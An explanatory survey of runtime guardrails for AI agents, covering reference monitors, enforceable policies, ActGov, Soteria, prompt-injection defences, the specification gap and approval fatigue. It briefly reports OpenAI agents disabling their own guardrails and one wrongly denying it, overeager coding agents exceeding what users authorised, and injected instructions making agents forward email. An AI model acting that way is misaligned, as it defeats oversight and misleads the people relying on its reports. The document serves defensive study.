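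Some facts exist only in text, so a database lookup cannot supply them. ActGov, built by Zhang and colleagues, uses ordinary software to fill in facts such as whether the task permits a given tool. It uses a language model for others, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, but the model can only choose from a fixed set of answers. A fixed policy then determines the verdict. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the verdict than if a model judged the whole action. However, if the model wrongly labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the policy will rely on that error even if its rule is sound.

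A finite list of facts also makes it possible to test a policy exhaustively before using it. Zhang and colleagues do this with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. They ask it to find a combination of facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that

policy(*r*, *v*) is true and requirement(*r*, *v*) is false

Any result is a gap in the policy, such as a combination of the listed facts for which the policy would allow an action that a stated security requirement forbids. If no such combination exists, the policy meets the requirement for every combination of those facts. The guarantee does not cover facts missing from the list or requirements that nobody wrote down.

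Rules can also cover the order of actions. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a bank-style workflow in which an agent must verify a customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and only then execute the transfer. A transfer proposed before the approval may look valid on its own. The guardrail checks it against the completed steps, denies it and returns a message naming the missing step, so the agent can complete that step, change its plan or refer the case to a person. The rules can also limit how often a step may run, which would stop some repeated payments. American Express reports no measurements of how well this works.

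### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that no program can avoid dates from the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel was more concerned about a legitimate user writing a program to take control of the machine than about outsiders, the focus of earlier defences.

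The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. An implementation has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these conditions to explain why GCOS III, an operating system of the time, was not secure. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. If the operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

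All three conditions apply to agents. The two OpenAI agents that disabled their own guardrails during coding work showed that those guardrails were not tamper-proof. If a toolkit's guardrails cover only the tools a developer has attached them to, some calls may go unchecked. A language model acting as judge fails the size condition because nobody can test its behaviour on every input. ActGov only partly meets that condition, because its policy is small enough to analyse but the model that supplies some of the facts is not.

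The panel also rejected the main alternative, hiring "tiger teams" to break into a system and then repair the flaws they found. Even after the repairs, no one could be sure the team had found every flaw, and if a team failed to get in, the system's security was unknown. This argument is an early version of the objection to reactive guardrails.

A reference monitor checks whether a user is authorised to do something. An agent normally works with its user's permissions, so if it follows a planted instruction to forward the user's email, it is using access that the user has. The original design did not address this problem. A policy that blocks the forwarding must use information beyond the user's identity, such as where the instruction or the recipient's address came from and what the agent has done so far.

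### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the policy. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, an enforceable policy has to meet these conditions:

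- Whether a run breaks the policy depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

He described these policies with automata, which are simple machines that move between states as each step occurs. One of his examples forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. A version for agents is "send nothing outside after reading a secret", which needs two states:

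| Current state | Agent proposes to read a secret | Agent proposes to send something outside | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read (start) | Allow, and move to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Deny | Allow |

The automaton allows an email at the start of a task and denies the identical email later. It can do this by remembering a single fact, whereas a guardrail that checks only the current action cannot. The same automaton would stop the agent that moves an internal file into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it, if the rule's author counted the file as a secret and the link as a way of sending. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the rule works only if its definition of sending covers them all.

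The rule also denies many harmless messages. For example, an agent that has read a password could not send an unrelated meeting invitation. The rule's author probably wants an information-flow policy, under which nothing the agent sends may reveal the secret. But whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. Checking this requires comparing runs, so no monitor of this type can enforce exactly this policy. It can enforce a stricter one, such as the automaton above, but this blocks some legitimate work.

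A monitor also cannot guarantee that something will eventually happen. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything other than provide the service, but it cannot guarantee that the seller ever provides it. The service could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the promise has never definitely been broken. A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's steps but not one counted in seconds, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program. For the shop, this means that a monitor can block an excessive refund but cannot make the agent pay one that is due. A monitor that can also insert its own actions, which Schneider's cannot, can enforce some of these policies.

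Several monitors working together enforce all of their policies at once, so developers can write and test small rules separately. Blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, and an agent that does nothing satisfies all such properties. A perfect compliance record therefore shows little unless the tester also counts completed tasks.

### Checking a whole plan, a single step or a finished trace

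Dantas and colleagues classify checks on agents by whether they happen before execution, at runtime or afterwards. In their scheme, "before execution" means before the agent begins its plan, so a check on one proposed action counts as a runtime check even though it happens before that action takes effect.

| What the check examines | Information available | What it can still prevent | In the shop |
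|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan, before the first action | Every branch of the plan, but no actual results | Any harm the plan would cause | Reject a plan that issues a refund without first looking up earlier ones |
| A single step, before it runs | The proposed action and all results so far | Harm from that action | Deny the $40 refund |
| The finished trace | Everything that happened | Only later harm | Find an order with $90 refunded and try to recover $10 |

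A system called Soteria uses all three. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, begin by translating a written policy into logical formulas. For an airline, one rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. The formula requires that for every cancellation *c* there is a check *c*′ such that

*c*′ comes before *c*, *c*′ concerns the same reservation, and *c*′ returned "true"

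A language model then writes a plan for the user's task in a restricted programming language, which makes every branch explicit. Before any tool runs, an automated verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every call will meet its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies every rule. In the paper's example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. It never checks whether the customer has already flown, so the proof fails. The system reports the broken rule to the model, which tries again, up to eight times.

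While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against the same formulas, using the actual results so far. The monitor is needed because the model carrying out the plan may depart from it, and because some plans never fully pass the verifier. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode can block the harmless lookup because it is not the planned next step.

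Checking the whole plan can cover obligations that a single-step check cannot. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read back any file it writes. A check on the write cannot establish that the read will follow, but the verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes it. This is consistent with Schneider's theorem, which does not apply to mechanisms that analyse a program's possible runs in advance. The agent may still ignore its plan, so Soteria checks again for unmet obligations when the task ends.

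Adding the components one at a time shows what each contributes. These results are for GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without breaking a rule | All tasks with no rule broken | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guardrail | 34% | 64% | 29 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 13 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 80% | 10 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 50% | 80% | 12 |
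| The same, plus a check on every step | 60% | 100% | 0 |

Verifying the plan reduced violations only modestly, and checking every step eliminated the rest. In the configuration with reusable parts, 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier, so most of the 12 violations there presumably occurred when the model departed from a sound plan. Verifying a plan therefore protects the user only if some mechanism also makes the agent follow it.

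He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score 100% almost by definition. The result shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture everything the airline wants. The proofs also assume that the tool descriptions are accurate, and they cover only plans without loops. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, Soteria stops the task because the proof is no longer reliable.

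### Designs against prompt injection

Several designs use explicit rules to limit what injected text can make an agent do. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It bases the agent's permitted steps on trusted input and restricts where data from untrusted sources may go. ACE makes the agent write an abstract plan before choosing particular tools. Progent restricts tools and their arguments according to the privileges a task needs. DRIFT validates the agent's behaviour during the task and isolates injected content.

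Zhang and colleagues compared these four with ActGov on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo contains fairly structured work in settings such as banking and travel. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent often has to learn from outside material what to act on. The results here are for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
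|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL and ACE stopped every attack in these tests but also blocked most or all of the legitimate work, probably because their structure is too rigid for tasks whose details emerge along the way. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in her inbox, the agent has to read the email to learn the account number, and an attacker could control that email. A design that forbids untrusted text from determining where money goes will block the payment.

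The size of the loss is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their own test set-up, which could partly explain why it scored zero with all four models they tried. They also had an interest in ActGov doing well, since it is their own system. On AgentDojo, Progent and DRIFT did much better than ActGov's other rivals and completed slightly more tasks than ActGov, so ActGov's advantage is mainly on the less predictable tasks.

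ActGov is also partly reactive. Over ten rounds with human review, a language model drafted its policy from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of successful attacks. The test paired tasks and attacks differently from the data used to write the policy, but the same attack may have appeared in both with a different task. On AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from about 24 of 280 to 2. This is good evidence that ActGov protects against familiar kinds of injection, but weaker evidence that it protects against new ones.

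A harder test applied each policy to the other collection. No attack succeeded in either case, but the agent completed far fewer tasks even when there was no attack. Completion fell from 60.0% to 10.0% on AgentDyn under the policy written for AgentDojo, and from 75.5% to 22.4% on AgentDojo under the policy written for AgentDyn. ActGov's policies therefore failed on unfamiliar tasks as an allow list does, by refusing legitimate work.

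The model that wrote the policy also mattered. In a version without human review, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks under a policy written by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only about 30% under policies written by two other models. All three policies held successful attacks to 0.7% or less, so measuring only security would have shown almost no difference between them.

### Checks on the form of commands and edits

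Some harmful actions are simply mistakes, and a guardrail can catch some of them without a policy about the agent's purpose. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the system rejects the action or the action has no effect, so the agent receives an error and can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place without raising an error, so nothing prompts the agent to correct it.

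Althoubi built a guardrail that checks shell commands in three ways. It uses the shell's own parser to test the syntax, confirms that the named program exists, and compares the options in the command with those in the program's help text. The test set contained 1,986 valid commands and 1,986 commands for each of four types of error: bad syntax, a nonexistent program, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

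| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, but with no verdict on one ambiguous type of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks caught every error of the kinds they test for. They caught half of the total because those kinds made up half of the test set, so the figure does not predict how many errors they would catch in real use. Every false positive came from the option check, when the help text omitted a real option or the software that read it missed one. Withholding a verdict on the ambiguous options caused no missed errors in this test, because none of the planted errors was of that type.

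Four-fifths of the commands in the test were invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If 20 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the three checks together would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 98 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and just issuing a warning for a suspicious option.

For edits to program files, the safest formats were those that make mistakes detectable. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and somebody has since added a line above them, the edit overwrites the wrong text and is still reported as successful. In Althoubi's tests, edits of this type silently corrupted 99.1% of files after the file shifted by one line. Edits that quote the exact text they replace never failed silently, because edits that no longer matched were refused. However, many valid edits also failed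 when the surrounding text had changed, and the agent had to try again. A tool that looks for the quoted text and refuses any ambiguous match made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

These checks work whatever caused the mistake, so they can stop a malformed command that nobody anticipated. But they do not test whether the action is a good idea, so a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder passes all three. Althoubi also assumes that the agent is not trying to get past the guardrail, and recommends a sandbox for agents that might.

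### Costs in completed tasks, money and time

In the customer-transaction experiment described earlier, a guardrail blocked most unsafe actions, but agents completed few tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax. They recommend measuring a guardrail by its safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken / all tasks

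An agent that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, and so does one that completes every task by breaking rules.

Soteria's results suggest that a guardrail does not have to lower an agent's success rate. With Claude Opus 4.6, the safe success rate on airline tasks rose from 52.0% without a guardrail to 88.0% with Soteria, and on 114 retail tasks it rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Three other guardrails, which checked actions but supplied no verified plan, reached at most 56.0% on airline tasks and 38.6% on retail tasks, so all three did worse on retail than no guardrail.

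Much of Soteria's gain seems to come from its plan helping Opus with the task itself. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human agent instead of making the change. The other guardrails in the comparison had no planner, and some of them might also improve if they had a plan.

The advantage was smaller in other tests. On 43 longer tasks involving files and command-line tools, Soteria raised Opus's safe success rate from 11.6% to 18.6%, but the share of tasks completed, safely or not, fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run, compared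 with none for Soteria.

Planning also raised the average cost per task in the airline tests, from $0.03 to $0.13 with GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The longer tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cut their cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43 by reducing wasted steps.

The delays vary with what a guardrail checks:

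- Althoubi's command checks took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. The first use of a program took longer, up to 2.85 seconds in 95% of cases, because the guardrail had to read its help text.
- Soteria's planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per customer message, depending on the model, and about 5 to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases.
- Soteria's check on each step added almost nothing. The median step in fact took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because the agent spent less time recovering from its own errors.

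These delays are short enough for most uses of agents. The evidence about completed tasks is less settled. In their review of this field, Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

Writing the rules also takes human effort. He and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model and then compared them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three collections of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. When they audited the results, they still found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and missed others.

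## Where explicit rules fall short of what was meant

A guardrail can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow what the rule's author wanted to prevent. The specification gap is the difference between a rule as written and what its author meant. It underlies the main objection to rule checking, which is that someone still has to foresee what to protect.

### Predicting effects instead of causes

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, raised this objection to proposals for mathematically proving AI systems safe in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said their supporters had not solved the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather see engineers ask directly what could go wrong and why. The objection applies to simpler rules too. The shop's cap on refunds, for example, still required foresight, but of effects rather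 than causes.

Forbidding an effect that is harmful in almost any situation, such as the deletion of a shop's order database, takes far less foresight than predicting its causes. The shop's owner can list what the business must not lose, including its money, its customers' data and that database. The list changes slowly, and most of it predates AI agents, whereas the ways an agent might cause such a loss change with each new model and attack technique.

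The advantage shrinks when an effect is harmful in one situation and wanted in another. Sending a file to a supplier may be the agent's job or a leak. A rule that separates the two has to describe the circumstances, which can be as varied as the causes. People also overlook effects that seem obvious afterwards. AISI's staff had not told their agents to avoid deceiving real people, because the instruction did not seem clearly necessary.

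### Rules that the available controls cannot express

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. The agent reads the file, but blocking an action requires a separate control, such as a deny rule for a particular command. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often the security rules in these files have a matching control.

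Yan collected the files of 481 public GitHub repositories in August 2026. A program split them into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules, meaning that ignoring them could harm security or privacy. It judged that Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce the whole rule without extra code for 144 of the 870, or 16.6%.

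Yan warns that this estimate is too high. Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the candidates without seeing the model's answers. Their reconciled labels supported only about 35% of the model's matches and included security rules the model had missed. Correcting for both errors lowers the estimate to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under a looser standard, which accepts a control that targets the right command but does not cover the whole rule, one practitioner's labels gave 14.3%, so the choice of standard affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

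These examples from the study show where the controls fall short.

| Rule in the file | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run a certain command that handles credentials | Yes | A deny rule can block that command |
| Commit and push code only when asked | Yes | The control can ask the user each time |
| Publish the package only when making a release | No | The control cannot tell a release from any other occasion |
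| Never commit secrets | No | No control reads the contents of a commit |
| Read a certain data field but never write to it | No | Rules about file paths cannot single out a field |

Some of the other 95.6% of rules may still be protected, because Yan did not count scripts that developers add themselves, such as a scanner that looks for secrets. Yan also excluded controls that would work only by blocking many safe actions too. For example, forbidding publishing altogether would prevent unwanted releases along with wanted ones. The word search also found only 63 of the 95 rules that a practitioner identified by reading 50 files in full, and many of the repositories were small, recent projects. Despite these limits, the study shows that built-in controls rarely fit exactly what developers mean.

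Developers also get no indication of which rules are backed by a control. A rule's wording was little help, since the model classified only slightly more of the rules beginning with "never" (23%) than of those beginning with "do not" (19%) as having controls.

A richer rule language can close part of this gap. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules through the operating system, using a language that can express exceptions and conditions on earlier events. Of the 607 written policies that its researchers translated, 28% used a condition on earlier events and 35% used an exception. However, the researchers had selected policies that an operating system could enforce, so the test leaves out the rules that are hardest to express.

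Duties are harder to express than prohibitions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into rules for an access-control system called the Policy Machine. The system enforces a duty stated with "must" only as a permission. A policy that staff must record every refund would become a rule that they may do so. Schneider's theorem points to the same difficulty, since a monitor that can only block actions cannot cause a required action to happen.

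### Rules that omit a case

A rule that leaves out a case still works as written, so testing against the rule shows no error. According to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), earlier work on turning prose into access rules did not focus on the purpose of a permission. For example, a company might let staff read customers' addresses to deliver their parcels. If the formal rule omits this purpose, an agent can read the addresses for any reason.

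Mathematical proof does not reveal such an omission either. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a way to prove that the software around a model keeps its actions within limits, whatever the model tries to do. The method guards against specifications that merely restate what the program already does. But when the researchers removed parts of the method to test their importance, they found that a specification could pass the verifier and three further checks while leaving safety-critical actions unmonitored.

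Independent software can also repeat an omission if it works from the same specification. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether messages between agents lead them to break policies on matters such as payments and account access. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has approved a payment, and software scores the result. Zhu separately wrote a second scoring program, compared it with the first on 1,200 cases, and found no disagreements. Both programs also correctly rejected 2,000 records that Zhu had altered.

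Zhu cautions that these checks show consistency with the "same authored specifications" and do not confirm that the specifications say what was intended. No human reviewed whether the policies made sense or the scenarios were realistic. For instance, if a policy didn't mention that approvals expire, both programs would accept a payment based on an expired approval. Someone who knows the business would have to notice the missing condition.

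### Rules mistranslated from prose

People can misread the controls they configure. Yan's study used a table of what each Claude Code control does, and one entry said that a setting limits the directories a tool can use, when it actually grants access to more. Yan found the mistake in a later audit, and it changed none of the study's labels. A developer who made the same mistake would widen the agent's access while trying to narrow it. Another setting lists permitted internet domains, but it blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on strict enforcement.

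Language models make translating policies into rules much cheaper. In the ActPlane test, agents translated the 607 policies in 34 minutes at $0.028 each, compared with an estimated $11 for a rule written by a software engineer. The researchers checked that the rules compiled, which shows that they are well formed but not that they match what the policies meant. Two language-model agents therefore reviewed all the translations for meaning, and people reviewed 100.

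Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which language models translated prose into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The output was usually valid PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The error rate for simple rules is probably lower, because describing a planning problem is a larger job than writing one permission.

Small error rates also add up across a policy. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only an 18% chance of translating a 33-rule policy without a mistake.

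Back-translation is a useful but incomplete way to find mistakes in a formal rule. It turns the rule back into prose for comparison with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies*, this check found 26 of 31 errors when one model both wrote the rules and judged them, and 24 when a model from another family was the judge. The researchers devised five of the six kinds of error in the test, so the check might do worse on mistakes they did not think of.

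According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a complete check would have to show that the prose and the formal policy lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can test this directly, because the prose is ambiguous. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a rule against "sharing customer data" covers an email to the customer's accountant, but a formal policy has to choose one reading.

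### Facts that the checker cannot see

Some rules are complete and correctly translated but depend on information the checker lacks. One CLAUDE.md file contained a rule to delete a team only after all its members had shut down. Claude Code's permission rules can recognise the delete command but not whether the team's members have shut down. A developer could fix this by adding code that looks up their status, but extra code helps less when the information is not in any computer system.

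The checker also cannot detect actions that bypass it, so *Containment Verification* recommends adding a sandbox. The paper's proof does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because the method checks what an agent does and not the meaning of what it writes. That check would not have caught the message in which an OpenAI agent wrongly denied turning off its guardrails.

The hardest fact to give a checker is often what an action will cause later. A checker can read the dose in a prescription, but it needs a model of the patient to predict the dose's effect.

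### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to supply such predictions explicitly. Their approach has three components:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's output, including the uncertainty.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

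Like Anderson's panel in 1972, they argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point to civil engineering, where about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4%.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI meets the specification for *n* steps. The probability that it will do so in the real world is then at least

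(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an error probability *ε* of one in 1,000 per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error probability of about one in 100,000. The formula gives a minimum, so the real system may do better. But in an open environment the value of *ε* is hard to justify, because it has to account for situations the model's makers did not think of.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models are possible for the real world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about a proposal that machines which make DNA should prove it safe for humans before making it. He thinks this would require something like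 a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

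The third reply is sound, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. The second overlooks Dalrymple and colleagues' own requirement that people be able to audit the model behind a guarantee. An AI might plan successfully using a model that no person can understand. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. They also concede that specifications become harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, can depend on many facts about the person who receives it.

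Nora Ammann defended the approach less than a year later in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because safety in natural language seems too difficult to specify formally. She considers it better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

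In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that models could be both reliably cautious and useful. He also objected that supporters cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. He thought monitoring the system in use was an excellent idea, but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last criticism goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the world matches the model, and monitoring can check whether it does. Still, the criticism shows that the approach depends on anomaly detection in situations the model does not cover.

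Work since 2025 has shifted towards better-understood systems. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised machine learning because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that plan to tools for modelling and proof. She also reports that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely.

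The programme's first focus is now cybersecurity. Formal proof has its best record in software, where engineers can describe much of the relevant world exactly. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This does not settle whether the approach can work in open environments. In her thesis, Ammann also acknowledges, as Hatfield-Dodds did, that as machines take over more of the proof, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to examine those most carefully.

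Researchers are also trying to learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that learned models can support proofs because researchers can measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. A mistake in an observation or in the system's memory can still lead to an unsafe decision. A model can also have a low average error but fail mainly in rare situations, where novel failures are likely to occur.

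### The price of allow lists

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered the criticism about DNA with a simpler proposal. The machine would make only sequences on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. It would not need a model of human biology to work out which sequences are safe, but a scientist with a new and harmless sequence would have to wait for approval.

A general-purpose agent meets unlisted but legitimate requests far more often, as ActGov's losses on unfamiliar tasks showed.

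Zhu's experiment shows how a restriction can help with some tasks and hurt others. In teams of four agents, the last agent broke the policy in 21.4% of risky cases when it received a colleague's message, compared with 1.0% when Zhu hid the message. Blocking such messages therefore seems to help in risky cases, but in other tasks the message contained information that the agent needed to work safely, and delivering it raised the share of tasks completed safely by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu constructed both kinds of task, so the figures do not show how common each is in practice.

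Blocked work also creates pressure to widen permissions. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, people soon notice a wrongful refusal, but the quickest remedy is to add a permission, and people rarely complain about having too many. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to correct a delivery address, and the shop gives the agent a tool for editing customer records. The agent can now also change the email address on an account, which may be enough to let a thief take it over. After a year of such additions, the allow list could permit much of what its author meant to exclude. This argument is based on incentives, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that allow lists block legitimate tasks.

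Some rule writers avoid blocking legitimate work by having rules send a notification instead. In the rules produced for ActPlane, 66% of the clauses only send a notification, 29% block the action and 5% end the program. A notification cannot prevent irreversible harm unless somebody reads it in time.

Narrower, temporary permissions could help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends automatically turning written requirements, including the user's request, into a policy that grants only the access needed. Permissions derived from a single request could expire when the task ends, so they would not accumulate. But an operator would rarely have time to review a new policy for every request, so a mistranslated rule could take effect before anyone had read it.

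## Letting a model or a person approve each action

Nobody can write out in advance what a user will want from every request. When a decision depends on what the user wants, developers have a person or a language model decide, just before an action runs, whether it should go ahead. The main question is usually whether the user authorised that particular action.

### What the user authorised

The same action can be acceptable one day and forbidden the next. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while it has delegated authority, but not after someone withdraws that authority. Ordinary code can check the delegation if a database records it. But people who use coding agents often give permission in loose phrases such as "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code). This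 doesn't specify which branches are old or whether the agent may also delete the copies on a shared server.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines a user's effective mandate as what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. An agent that goes materially beyond this mandate is overeager, even if it is trying to help. Applying this definition doesn't require a list of forbidden actions, but someone has to judge what a reasonable user would think.

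Agents are more likely to stay within their mandate when the user states it explicitly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included a consent declaration. Removing the declaration raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use.

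Language models can also accurately judge whether an action is permitted when the evidence is explicit. Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each placing the same operation in two contexts that allowed it and two that forbade it. Two of the eight reviewers matched the experts' labels on all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because a request for a refund, for example, contains no harmful content.

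The experiment also showed how a broken reviewer can look safe. When the researchers asked a small model for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of the cases. The software blocked the action each time, so anyone counting blocked actions would have mistaken these failures for the model's decisions to block.

### Approval by people

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97%.

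Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which means they do object to some kinds of request. However, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

People often stop examining approval prompts after answering many of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that pressure to deliver work also leads people to click "allow". When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and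 the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that previews of an action's effects would lead to better decisions, but leaves this hypothesis untested.

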